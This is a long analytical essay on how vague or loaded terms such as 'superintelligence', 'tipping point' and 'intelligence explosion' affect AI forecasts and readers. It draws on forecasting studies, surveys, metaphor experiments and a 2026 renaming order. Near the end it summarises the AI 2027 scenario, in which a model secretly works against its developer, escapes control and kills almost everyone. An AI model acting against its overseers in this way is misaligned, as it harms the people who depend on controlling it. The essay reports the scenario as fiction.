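In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

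Both statements can be true. Suppose the index rises 10 points a year. At first people are responsible for all 10, and later AI is responsible for 4 of them. AI has become a major factor, but progress is no faster, perhaps because discoveries have become harder to make. The October report was about acceleration, and Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI's contribution, which is all that Ord's definition requires. Google could also release models more often, with a smaller improvement each time, while the index kept rising at the same rate.

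Some tension remains. The October report credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. If Kavukcuoglu's "recent gains" included that score, there are two competing explanations for it. Google could resolve the question by estimating how far the index would have risen without AI's help. Readers cannot tell from the phrase "recursive self-improvement" whether he was making that comparison.

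### Correcting a number

Supporters of measurable terms can reply that people can publicly correct a flawed measure but have nothing to correct in an undefined word. METR's record supports this reply. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks by 34% and revised its estimates for 14 models. Two months later, METR (2026) explained that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

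Outsiders can check the work too, because METR publishes its code and much of its data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in those times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A writer can therefore be more confident that horizons are doubling every few months than that a particular model has a horizon of 16 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test for a possible bias from stronger people working on the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data.

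Numbers also helped Cotra notice her mistake. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. The confidence interval was wide, so she could not be sure, but she had a specific prediction to reconsider. Someone who had predicted "a leap in coding ability" could have counted the same result as a success.

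However, readers can correct a claim only if they can see the evidence for it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment, saying it could help other AI developers. METR disclosed the redactions and described what it could, but readers who doubt that progress has doubled in speed can't repeat the analysis and have to decide how much to trust METR's judgement.

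## Do vague words make forecasts worse?

A forecast can be vague about what will happen ("the singularity is coming") or about how likely it is ("there is a real chance of war"). Researchers have good evidence that vague probabilities make forecasts less accurate. They know much less about the effect of vague event descriptions, because nobody can score a forecast until someone decides what would count as it coming true. Surveys of AI researchers show that people can give inconsistent answers even after reading exact definitions.

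### A "serious possibility"

The CIA analyst Sherman Kent described the best-known case in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Kent what odds he and his colleagues had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had all agreed to the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

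Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, tried to prevent this with a fixed vocabulary. They began with eleven phrases, but these drew finer distinctions than their evidence supported, so they cut the list to five:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
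| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent and his colleagues kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out phrases like "serious possibility". Their list has no phrase for a 15% chance. Kent also noticed that a correct phrase could mislead. A 30% chance of something important is alarming, but a reader who sees "improbable" may stop worrying.

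Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One poet told him that his artificial definitions gave language "a bogus precision". The poets wanted to keep phrases such as "may well", which let them hint at odds when the evidence would not support "probably". Kent considered this fudging. Critics of the term "phase transition" similarly complain that writers use it to hint at a threshold they could not defend.

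Kent accepted one of the poets' arguments, though he wrote that he deplored it. They argued that many readers are poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. Some words are less prone to this than others. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reports a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions.

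### What rounding costs

Kent assumed analysts could judge odds more finely than they wrote them down. Many foreign-policy experts doubt this and think exact figures would add only arbitrary detail. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested Kent's assumption in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 participants gave numerical probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date.

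Friedman and colleagues rounded each probability to the middle of a broader category and measured how much worse the forecasts became. With two categories, for example, every forecast above 50% becomes 75% and every forecast below 50% becomes 25%. That is about as much as a reader learns from "we judge that this will happen". They scored forecasts by squared error, (q − x)², where q is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. On average, rounding increased the error by these amounts:

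| Forecasters | Seven official US intelligence terms | Three levels of confidence | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 6.1% | 236% | 562% |
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

A little algebra shows why the best forecasters lose most. If an event's true probability is p, a forecast of q has an expected score of

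p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Rounding does the most damage to forecasters who can tell near-certain events from likely ones. If a forecaster correctly says 95% and rounding changes this to 75%, the expected score rises from 0.0475 to 0.0875, which is 84% worse. Rounding a correct forecast of 70% to 75% makes the expected score only about 1% worse.

The superforecasters' percentage increases are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.06 counts as 500%. Even on the median question, though, rounding to two categories increased their error by 142%. Rounding occasionally helped. With seven equal categories, it slightly improved the median result for the most extreme forecasts across all participants, probably because some of them were overconfident.

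These results apply only partly to AI. Participants forecast an average of 76 days ahead, not decades. The organisers also wrote every question precisely enough for a judge to decide the outcome, so the study measures how much vague odds reduce the accuracy of forecasts about well-defined events. "A 70% chance of AGI by 2030" gives exact odds on an event that people define differently, and nobody can estimate from this study how much those differing definitions reduce accuracy.

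### How readers interpret the words

Rounding forecasts to the official seven-term scale reduced most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1%. A short list of defined words may therefore be good enough, provided readers take each word to mean roughly the middle of its category. Psychologists have tested whether readers do this, using reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability above 66% and "very likely" as one above 90%.

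Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some with the probability word changed. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the IPCC meant. Among those who saw only the words, 3% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%, the IPCC's threshold for the term. Among those who could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, the figure was 6%. This test is strict, and about two-thirds of each group gave ranges that lay partly above 90%, but the table made little difference on either measure. Readers' best estimates were consistently too close to 50%.

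Budescu, Por and colleagues extended the research to 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Budescu (2016) reports in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that the almost 11,000 responses showed the same drift towards 50% in every sample. Printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", worked much better than giving them in a table. Readers' estimates matched the guidelines more often, and readers distinguished the terms more clearly and interpreted them more similarly across languages.

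Budescu also wants the IPCC to move its thresholds, because most people use "very likely" for a much wider range than 90–100%. He and his colleagues calculated new thresholds from the way Americans use the terms and tested them on Australian and British readers. About 40% of these readers' estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. This result is a practical argument for Carnap's requirement that a new concept stay similar to the old one, since readers keep using the old one. But most estimates fell outside even the new ranges, so writers who want readers to know the odds need to print the numbers too.

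### Two milestones, seventy years apart

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask for numbers and define the event, which should leave little room for misunderstanding. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Some forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concerned feasibility, not adoption, and excluded cases such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

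An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. However, when Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found where the average passed 50%, so these are not the median researcher's dates. The gap was also more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be an accident of who answered.

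They do not know what causes it. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. The most popular answers were in computing and mathematics, close to the respondents' own work. Thinking about specific jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some people may also have imagined companies actually replacing their staff, despite the instruction.

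AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends, with moderate confidence, combining the two forecasts. This is reasonable if the forecasts differ only because the questions were worded differently. If respondents saw a real difference between the milestones, the combined date is not a forecast of either one.

The form of the question affected the forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. Researchers asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked how likely it was within a set number of years put it 34 years away.

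One group of respondents gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group gave a median of 10% that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, even though losing control is only one way for AI advances to cause such a disaster. Perhaps naming a cause made the event easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the graduates saw the odds of other unlikely events.

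The survey's dates are now mainly of historical interest. Its respondents gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. According to VentureBeat, AI helped to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, three years after the survey. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* on methods still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

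### Forecasting a vote

A panel of experts answered a more recent question about AGI in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

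The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and in what year this would happen if it did. It did not ask when such a system would exist. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. The summary "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition that the panel agrees before 2100. A forecaster with exactly these answers would give agreement by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts' conditional forecast reached 75% in 2065, so this forecaster's overall probability would not pass 50% until the late 2050s.

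A vote settles the question without anyone having to test an AI in every occupation. But forecasters have to predict their colleagues' judgement as well as the technology. They could reasonably expect AGI in 2040 and agreement that it has arrived in 2045. A footnote describes the milestone as surpassing "top human performance" on the vast majority of tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

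The institute had already had trouble with a question of this kind. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description. An expert could answer 23% either because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose it or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would. The institute corrected the announcement, but readers of the original could not have told that the experts had been asked a different question.

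The same label can also hide different definitions. "HLMI" stands for high-level machine intelligence in the 2023 survey. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it stands for human-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the term for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and reports a median forecast of 2030. That is 17 years earlier than the 2023 survey's 2047. But the 2030 forecast's definition leaves out physical work and cost, and different people answered at a different time, so the dates alone do not show how much the forecasters disagree.

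### What were the researchers agreeing to?

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The paper defines an intelligence explosion in two ways. Its table of terms describes AI developing better AI, each time "faster and better than the last time", resulting in "exponential growth in AI capabilities". The interview questions instead refer to "explosive growth in AI capabilities beyond our comprehension". In both definitions, the process eventually continues without human help.

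The wording in the table is hard to reconcile with itself, because growth is faster than exponential if each round is both quicker and more productive than the last. The other version adds a claim about what people can understand, which is close to Vinge's original idea of the singularity and does not follow from speed. An interviewee who heard this definition and the question "Do you expect this dynamic?" had several claims to consider:

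- AI will develop more advanced AI.
- Each round will go faster than the one before.
- The results will be beyond human comprehension.
- People will no longer need to take part.

Someone who rejected only the third could answer "no", and so could someone who thought AI would never do useful research. Field and colleagues reduced this problem by also asking whether participants were sceptical of parts of the idea. Only two participants clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the 25 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. One researcher at a leading AI company thought people had an "all or nothing view" of something that would be gradual. Another defended the word "singularity" because they could not see what would follow such rapid self-improvement.

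Twenty of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Some of them may not have expected an intelligence explosion, since automated research could also be dangerous by concentrating power in one company, even if progress only doubled in speed. Field and colleagues also report that participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" and "singularity" in fairly similar ways but differed greatly about when an intelligence explosion would happen and how quickly, so they seem to have shared a rough idea of what would happen more than a forecast.

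The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues used a more measurable version, asking about the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median researcher gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022. The median researcher gave only a 20% chance when asked directly about explosive progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence. These answers are compatible, because the argument is only that progress "could" accelerate this much, and over a longer period. But a writer could cite the first figure to report that researchers were evenly divided over an intelligence explosion, or the second to report that they mostly doubted one.

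### Accuracy, scoring and comparison

None of these studies tested whether defining an event makes forecasts of it more accurate. Such a test would be hard to design. If researchers asked one group about "AGI by 2030" and another about a list of exact criteria, they could clearly score only the second group's forecasts. A definition may help indirectly by showing forecasters which data to look at, but it may also lead them to focus on the wording and forget the larger question.

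The benefit for scoring is much clearer. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 70% chance, and an AI then meets one common definition but not another. The forecaster's squared error is 0.09 on one reading and 0.49 on the other, and the forecaster will naturally prefer the first. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also predicted the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the experts could see within weeks that their forecasts were probably too low. But a question that is easy to score may still be the wrong one to ask. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues, about limits on AI development, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk people are worried about.

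Forecasts need the same wording, format and definition to be comparable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the forecast dates moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Whatever made occupations seem harder to automate presumably affected both surveys, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than either date. The near-match between 2047 in their 2023 survey and 2050 in the 2026 panel deserves less trust, because the first forecast is about machines doing every task and the second is about a vote.

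## Do loaded words change what readers believe?

Experiments show that a technology's name can change how readers feel about it, though the name may have less effect on what they think the technology can do. Most of this research is about everyday terms such as "algorithm" and "robot". Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on "superintelligence", "AGI" or "singularity", so any claim about how those words affect readers is inferred from research on other words.

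### Algorithm, robot or artificial intelligence?

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested ten names that researchers use for systems that make or support decisions. In the first of two experiments, each of 397 people, most of them British, saw one name with no description of the system and rated what it referred to:

| Property | Share of the variation in ratings due to the name | How "artificial intelligence" compared |
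|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% | Less familiar than "computer program", more than "robot" |
| Tangibility | 36% | Harder to picture than "robot", easier than "algorithm" |
| Competence | 18% | More capable than "algorithm" or "sophisticated statistical model" |
| Controllability | 14% | Harder to control than "computer program" or "robot" |
| Human-likeness | 14% | More human than most of the other names |
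| Complexity | 11% | More complex than "computer" or "automated system" |

The largest effects are the least interesting because they reflect a real difference. People who found a robot easier to picture than an algorithm were right, since a robot has a shape. The ratings for competence and control are more informative because a writer could use several of these names for the same piece of software.

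The names made no detectable difference when the questions were more specific. Participants judged whether the system would do better or worse than a person at 13 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 meant equally well. For "artificial intelligence", the estimates ranged from 3.8 for predicting the weather to 1.9 for diagnosing mental illness. None of the other nine names differed from it by more than 0.14 points, and none of those differences was statistically significant. Langer and colleagues suspect that comparing the system with a human hid an effect, since people may put every machine in one category, "not a human". Alternatively, people may rely less on a name when they have a concrete task to think about. If so, a writer who has to use a loaded term could reduce its effect by adding an example.

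In the second experiment, 622 people read about an employee called Chris. In one version, a system assigned him factory machinery to check, and in the other it evaluated his call-centre work from recordings. Within each version, only the name of the decision-maker varied. Overall, participants trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence", and they thought the algorithm and the statistical model were fairer. The name had no effect on their answers to a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just.

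"Sophisticated statistical model" describes many systems more exactly than "artificial intelligence" does, but in the first experiment people found it less familiar, harder to picture and less capable. In the second, a system with that name got the best ratings for trust and fairness when it evaluated Chris's performance, and the worst when it assigned his work. A journalist who used the term instead of "AI" would therefore still influence readers, making the system look better or worse depending on the story.

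Langer and colleagues also warn that the choice of one word can determine whether a study replicates. An earlier researcher had found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a human manager who assigned work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "robot" or a "computer program", but when they called it an "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence", people trusted it significantly less than the manager. However, a significant result for one word and a non-significant result for another don't show that the two words have different effects. The participants also answered before ChatGPT existed, and "artificial intelligence" probably brings different things to mind now.

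### Beasts, viruses and explosions

Many of the loaded terms for AI's effects are metaphors, and psychologists have studied one pair of metaphors closely. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people to imagine a real virus infecting a city or a wild beast preying on it. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading, while those who imagined the beast all wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it.

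The researchers then gave other people a report that described crime in the fictional city of Addison as either a virus or a beast. Most readers favoured tougher enforcement in both cases, but more did when the report called crime a beast. In a later version, a single word was enough to produce the difference. Further experiments in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found an effect even among readers who could not remember which metaphor they had seen. Readers rarely said that the metaphor had influenced them.

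Other psychologists doubted the result. The crime report also included the phrases "defense systems have weakened" and "succumbed", which suit a virus better than a beast. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen and colleagues, 2014) added a version with no metaphor and found no difference between the effects of the beast and virus versions. People became more favourable to enforcement after reading about crime, whichever version they read. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) repeated the original studies and reported the same effect as they had. A metaphor can probably shift policy opinions under some conditions, but writers should not expect a large or reliable effect.

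If the effect carries over to AI, readers of an article about an "intelligence explosion" might favour a ban, while readers of one about "takeoff" might favour careful supervision, even if both articles described the same forecast. This is because people can prevent an explosion but can't steer one, whereas an aircraft that takes off has a pilot. This is a guess, and the crime studies measured what people wanted done, which is different from how likely they thought something was.

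### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics of dramatic language worry more that it will distract readers than that readers will believe it. They argue that stories about AI wiping out humanity draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim and, according to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), found that people who read such stories became more concerned about catastrophic risks and no less concerned about current harms.

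This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry. Institutions may work differently, because a research funder who spends a million dollars on one problem can't spend it on another. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI leave documented harms out of view, a claim that an experiment on individual readers can't settle.

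The argument also depends on dramatic stories causing the effects attributed to them. One version holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made people more concerned about existential risk. If so, dropping the dramatic words would have little effect on investment.

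Researchers could test words such as "superintelligence" in the same way. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a suitable design for a study of language that makes AI sound human. Participants state their views on AI, read material like what they might find online, and state their views again. For "superintelligence", two groups should get the same definition, perhaps "AI that outperforms the best experts in nearly every field", but only one should see the word. Otherwise the groups would read different claims, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the word or the claim had changed participants' minds. They could then ask both groups how likely such AI is by 2030 and what governments should do about it.

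### What happened to "tipping points"

Climate scientists have used a similar term, "tipping point", for about twenty years. Social scientists first used it for American neighbourhoods that were said to change quickly from mostly white to mostly Black after the share of non-white residents passed a threshold. Malcolm Gladwell popularised it in a 2000 bestseller, and the climate scientist James Hansen applied it to the climate in a 2005 lecture. More than 2,200 papers have followed. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop using the term as a framework for so many different changes.

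The IPCC defines a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly", so the change need not be abrupt or irreversible. The loss of an ice sheet is self-amplifying and irreversible, but it is not abrupt on a human timescale. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice was the first tipping point that climate scientists proposed, yet the ice's area shrinks in proportion to the forces warming the planet, and its loss seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying. Other writers have applied the term to electric cars, migration and food waste.

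Kopp and colleagues also question whether there is always a definite temperature at which a system tips. One review estimated that a major system of Atlantic currents would collapse at somewhere between 1.4 °C and 8.0 °C of warming. That range may not contain a single threshold, because in at least some climate models the currents collapse in some runs and survive in others with exactly the same emissions. If they collapsed in 30 runs out of 100, scientists could give only the probability of collapse for that emissions path, and more precise measurements would not reveal a temperature that separated safety from collapse.

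Early users of "tipping point" chose the term partly to make people act. In an influential 2008 study quoted by Kopp and colleagues, Timothy Lenton and others admitted that "convincingly established tipping points" were scarce but justified their review by the political demand for temperature targets. There is little evidence on whether this worked. In a survey, the British public knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and had more doubts that society could respond to them effectively. In an experiment, people who read about tipping points did not differ significantly from people who read about gradual climate change in how controllable they thought climate change was or in whether they thought action would help.

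Kopp and colleagues have better evidence that the term "tipping point" causes confusion. In 2017 interviews and surveys, participants in international climate negotiations commonly mixed up tipping points with the temperature targets that governments had agreed on. People still write about "the 1.5 °C tipping point", although 1.5 °C is a policy target and no known physical threshold lies exactly there. If the world passes 1.5 °C and nothing obvious happens, people may trust the next warning less.

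Defenders of the term can point out that the experiment found no sign of harm, and that Kopp and colleagues themselves only hypothesize that it promotes fear and fatalism. More than 200 researchers contributed to a 2023 report that uses "tipping points" for both climate dangers and rapid social changes that could help avert them. *Tipping into Confusion*, a researcher's comment on the dispute, calls the term shorthand for complex dynamics in which the feedbacks in a system change. The phrase "rapid change" would not tell readers that the feedbacks had changed.

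The proposed substitutes show how hard the term is to replace. Kopp and colleagues want scientists to say separately whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying. For dangers whose odds nobody can estimate, they suggest "unknown-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes, or "potential surprises" when addressing the public. The first phrase is accurate but too cumbersome for most newspaper readers. The second is easy to understand, but it is broad enough to include trivial or pleasant surprises as well as the loss of an ice sheet.

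Much of this applies to AI. People who use "phase transition" loosely may likewise mean speed, a threshold or irreversibility, and they can say which. Forecasters also risk confusing a benchmark with a threshold. Nordhaus's 20% growth rate is a convenient benchmark, but his model does not imply that the economy changes in kind at that rate. False alarms are just as much of a danger. Readers who had learned to expect AGI to change everything, and then heard Nvidia's chief executive announce in September that it had arrived, could reasonably have concluded that the warnings were exaggerated.

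The comparison is limited, though, because climate scientists at least agree on how to measure temperature and can run a model a hundred times with the same emissions, while AI forecasters have no comparable model of society. Kopp and colleagues also argue that tipping points rarely prompt new policies because they are abstract and hard to recognise while they are happening. This objection is weaker for AI, since hundreds of millions of people use it and events such as the break-in at Hugging Face are easy to notice and date.

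### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

Governments can also change a word's meaning by changing how their officials use it. On 19 September 2026, President Trump asked his Truth Social followers to choose a new name for artificial intelligence, a term he considered inaccurate. The options were "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump Polls Public on Renaming Artificial Intelligence*). Ten days later he signed an order that used a fourth name, "Super Intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*).

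The order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a clause under which the executive branch also "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of the new term.

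Until Congress passes a definition of "Super Intelligence", the term means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set.

The order's stated reason for the new name is that the technology has far outgrown what people imagined when they began to call it artificial intelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes its claim that the name "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of AI. This reason has some merit, since "artificial intelligence" was a loaded term too, as Bender argues, and nobody has to keep a name from the 1950s. But the order justifies the new name by what "today's frontier systems" can do, while its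 definition applies the name to every system that the old one covered.

The main criticism is that the name was already taken. Before Trump signed the order, Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out that he was borrowing an existing term of art, and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) explained that people used it for hypothetical machines that surpass humans across a broad range of tasks. The AI industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the order uses two capitalized words. Nobody can hear that difference in speech, and it disappeared from print within a day, when Dickey's *AI by any other name?* described the order as replacing "AI" with "superintelligence".

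Some politicians have refused to go along. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's state agencies to continue using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for large language models at or near superintelligence. Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy". Giella found that federal agencies mostly comply but often use both terms. A State Department web page, for example, calls a programme its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Wiley's lawyers write that the order may have other consequences if federal terms begin to differ from those in state laws, industry standards and company compliance programmes.

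The order made a fairly useful word less useful to forecasters. Earlier in the year, Toner had recommended "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's. Suppose a forecasting site posts the question "Will a US agency report using superintelligence by 2028?" In August 2026, "yes" would have been an extraordinary prediction, but now it could come true if an agency reports using a spam filter. Laws have the same problem. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports a proposal to ban one type of AI, six days before the order gave nearly the same name to all types. Anyone who read the proposal using the order's definition would think its sponsors wanted to ban spam filters too.

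The order's definition of its term is about as clear as the law on AI was before, but it is unlikely to help most readers. Readers of the IPCC's reports misjudged "very likely" even with the official definition available, and few people who see "Super Intelligence" on a government website will look up the statute. Some may conclude that ordinary software is more capable than it is, as Langer's participants did when they rated a system called simply "artificial intelligence" above one called an "algorithm". Others may get used to the word and stop taking it as a warning. When Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote this autumn that people could hardly stay in control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, he needed the number to make clear which kind he meant.

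## What does a written scenario add to a forecast?

A forecaster can also avoid loaded words by writing out, in order, the events they expect. The best-known attempt, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), describes the next few years of AI step by step, up to the possible extinction of humanity in 2030. Writing it exposed gaps in the authors' thinking, and because its events were dated, they could later measure how far off they had been. But many readers remembered mainly the year in the title and took it for a firmer prediction than the authors had made.

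### A story and its supplements

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented company that uses its AI to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of its models in February 2027. In March, OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any human. In October, a whistleblower reveals evidence that a later model is working against the company, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down, which leads to two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, has superintelligence by December, and loses control of an AI that eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it switches to a safer design and people stay in control.

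Behind the story are supplements with defined milestones and probabilities. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define a "superhuman coder" as an AI that "can do any coding tasks that the best AGI company engineer does", but much faster and at lower cost. They then make this exact. Using 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. A company with 200 engineers would in effect gain 180,000 copies of its best one. The definition covers only coding, and leaves out deciding which experiments are worth running. Their forecasts for this milestone, after allowing for factors outside their models, were:

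| Forecaster | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but the supplement's median forecasts for its arrival are one to six years later.

The authors wrote a story partly because they found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague" and wanted critics to say exactly where they disagreed. They also thought a story would feel more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument, much as Cotra prefers milestones that people can picture. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo adds that two people who have each written a dated story can find where their expectations diverge. Their stories might match for three years, until one has an intelligence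 explosion and the other a gradual change in the economy.

Kokotajlo also says writing made him think of things he would otherwise have missed. Preparing *AI 2027* involved war games in which people played governments and companies. In one, the players told their AIs to build reliable lie detectors. Two rival governments could then have questioned each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made possible an agreement that had seemed unverifiable. The president also used the detectors to test his own officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

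Lifland told Filan that, when working on the slowdown ending, he and his co-authors had tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months. They could not come up with international politics that allowed such a long delay and still seemed realistic. Such a future may be unlikely, or they may just have failed to imagine it, but they would not have run into this question if they had only estimated the probability of a good outcome.

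### What 2027 stood for

*AI 2027* attracted far more attention than its authors expected. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, recommended it. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, and in September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project. Lifland thinks the name was one reason so many people focused on the date.

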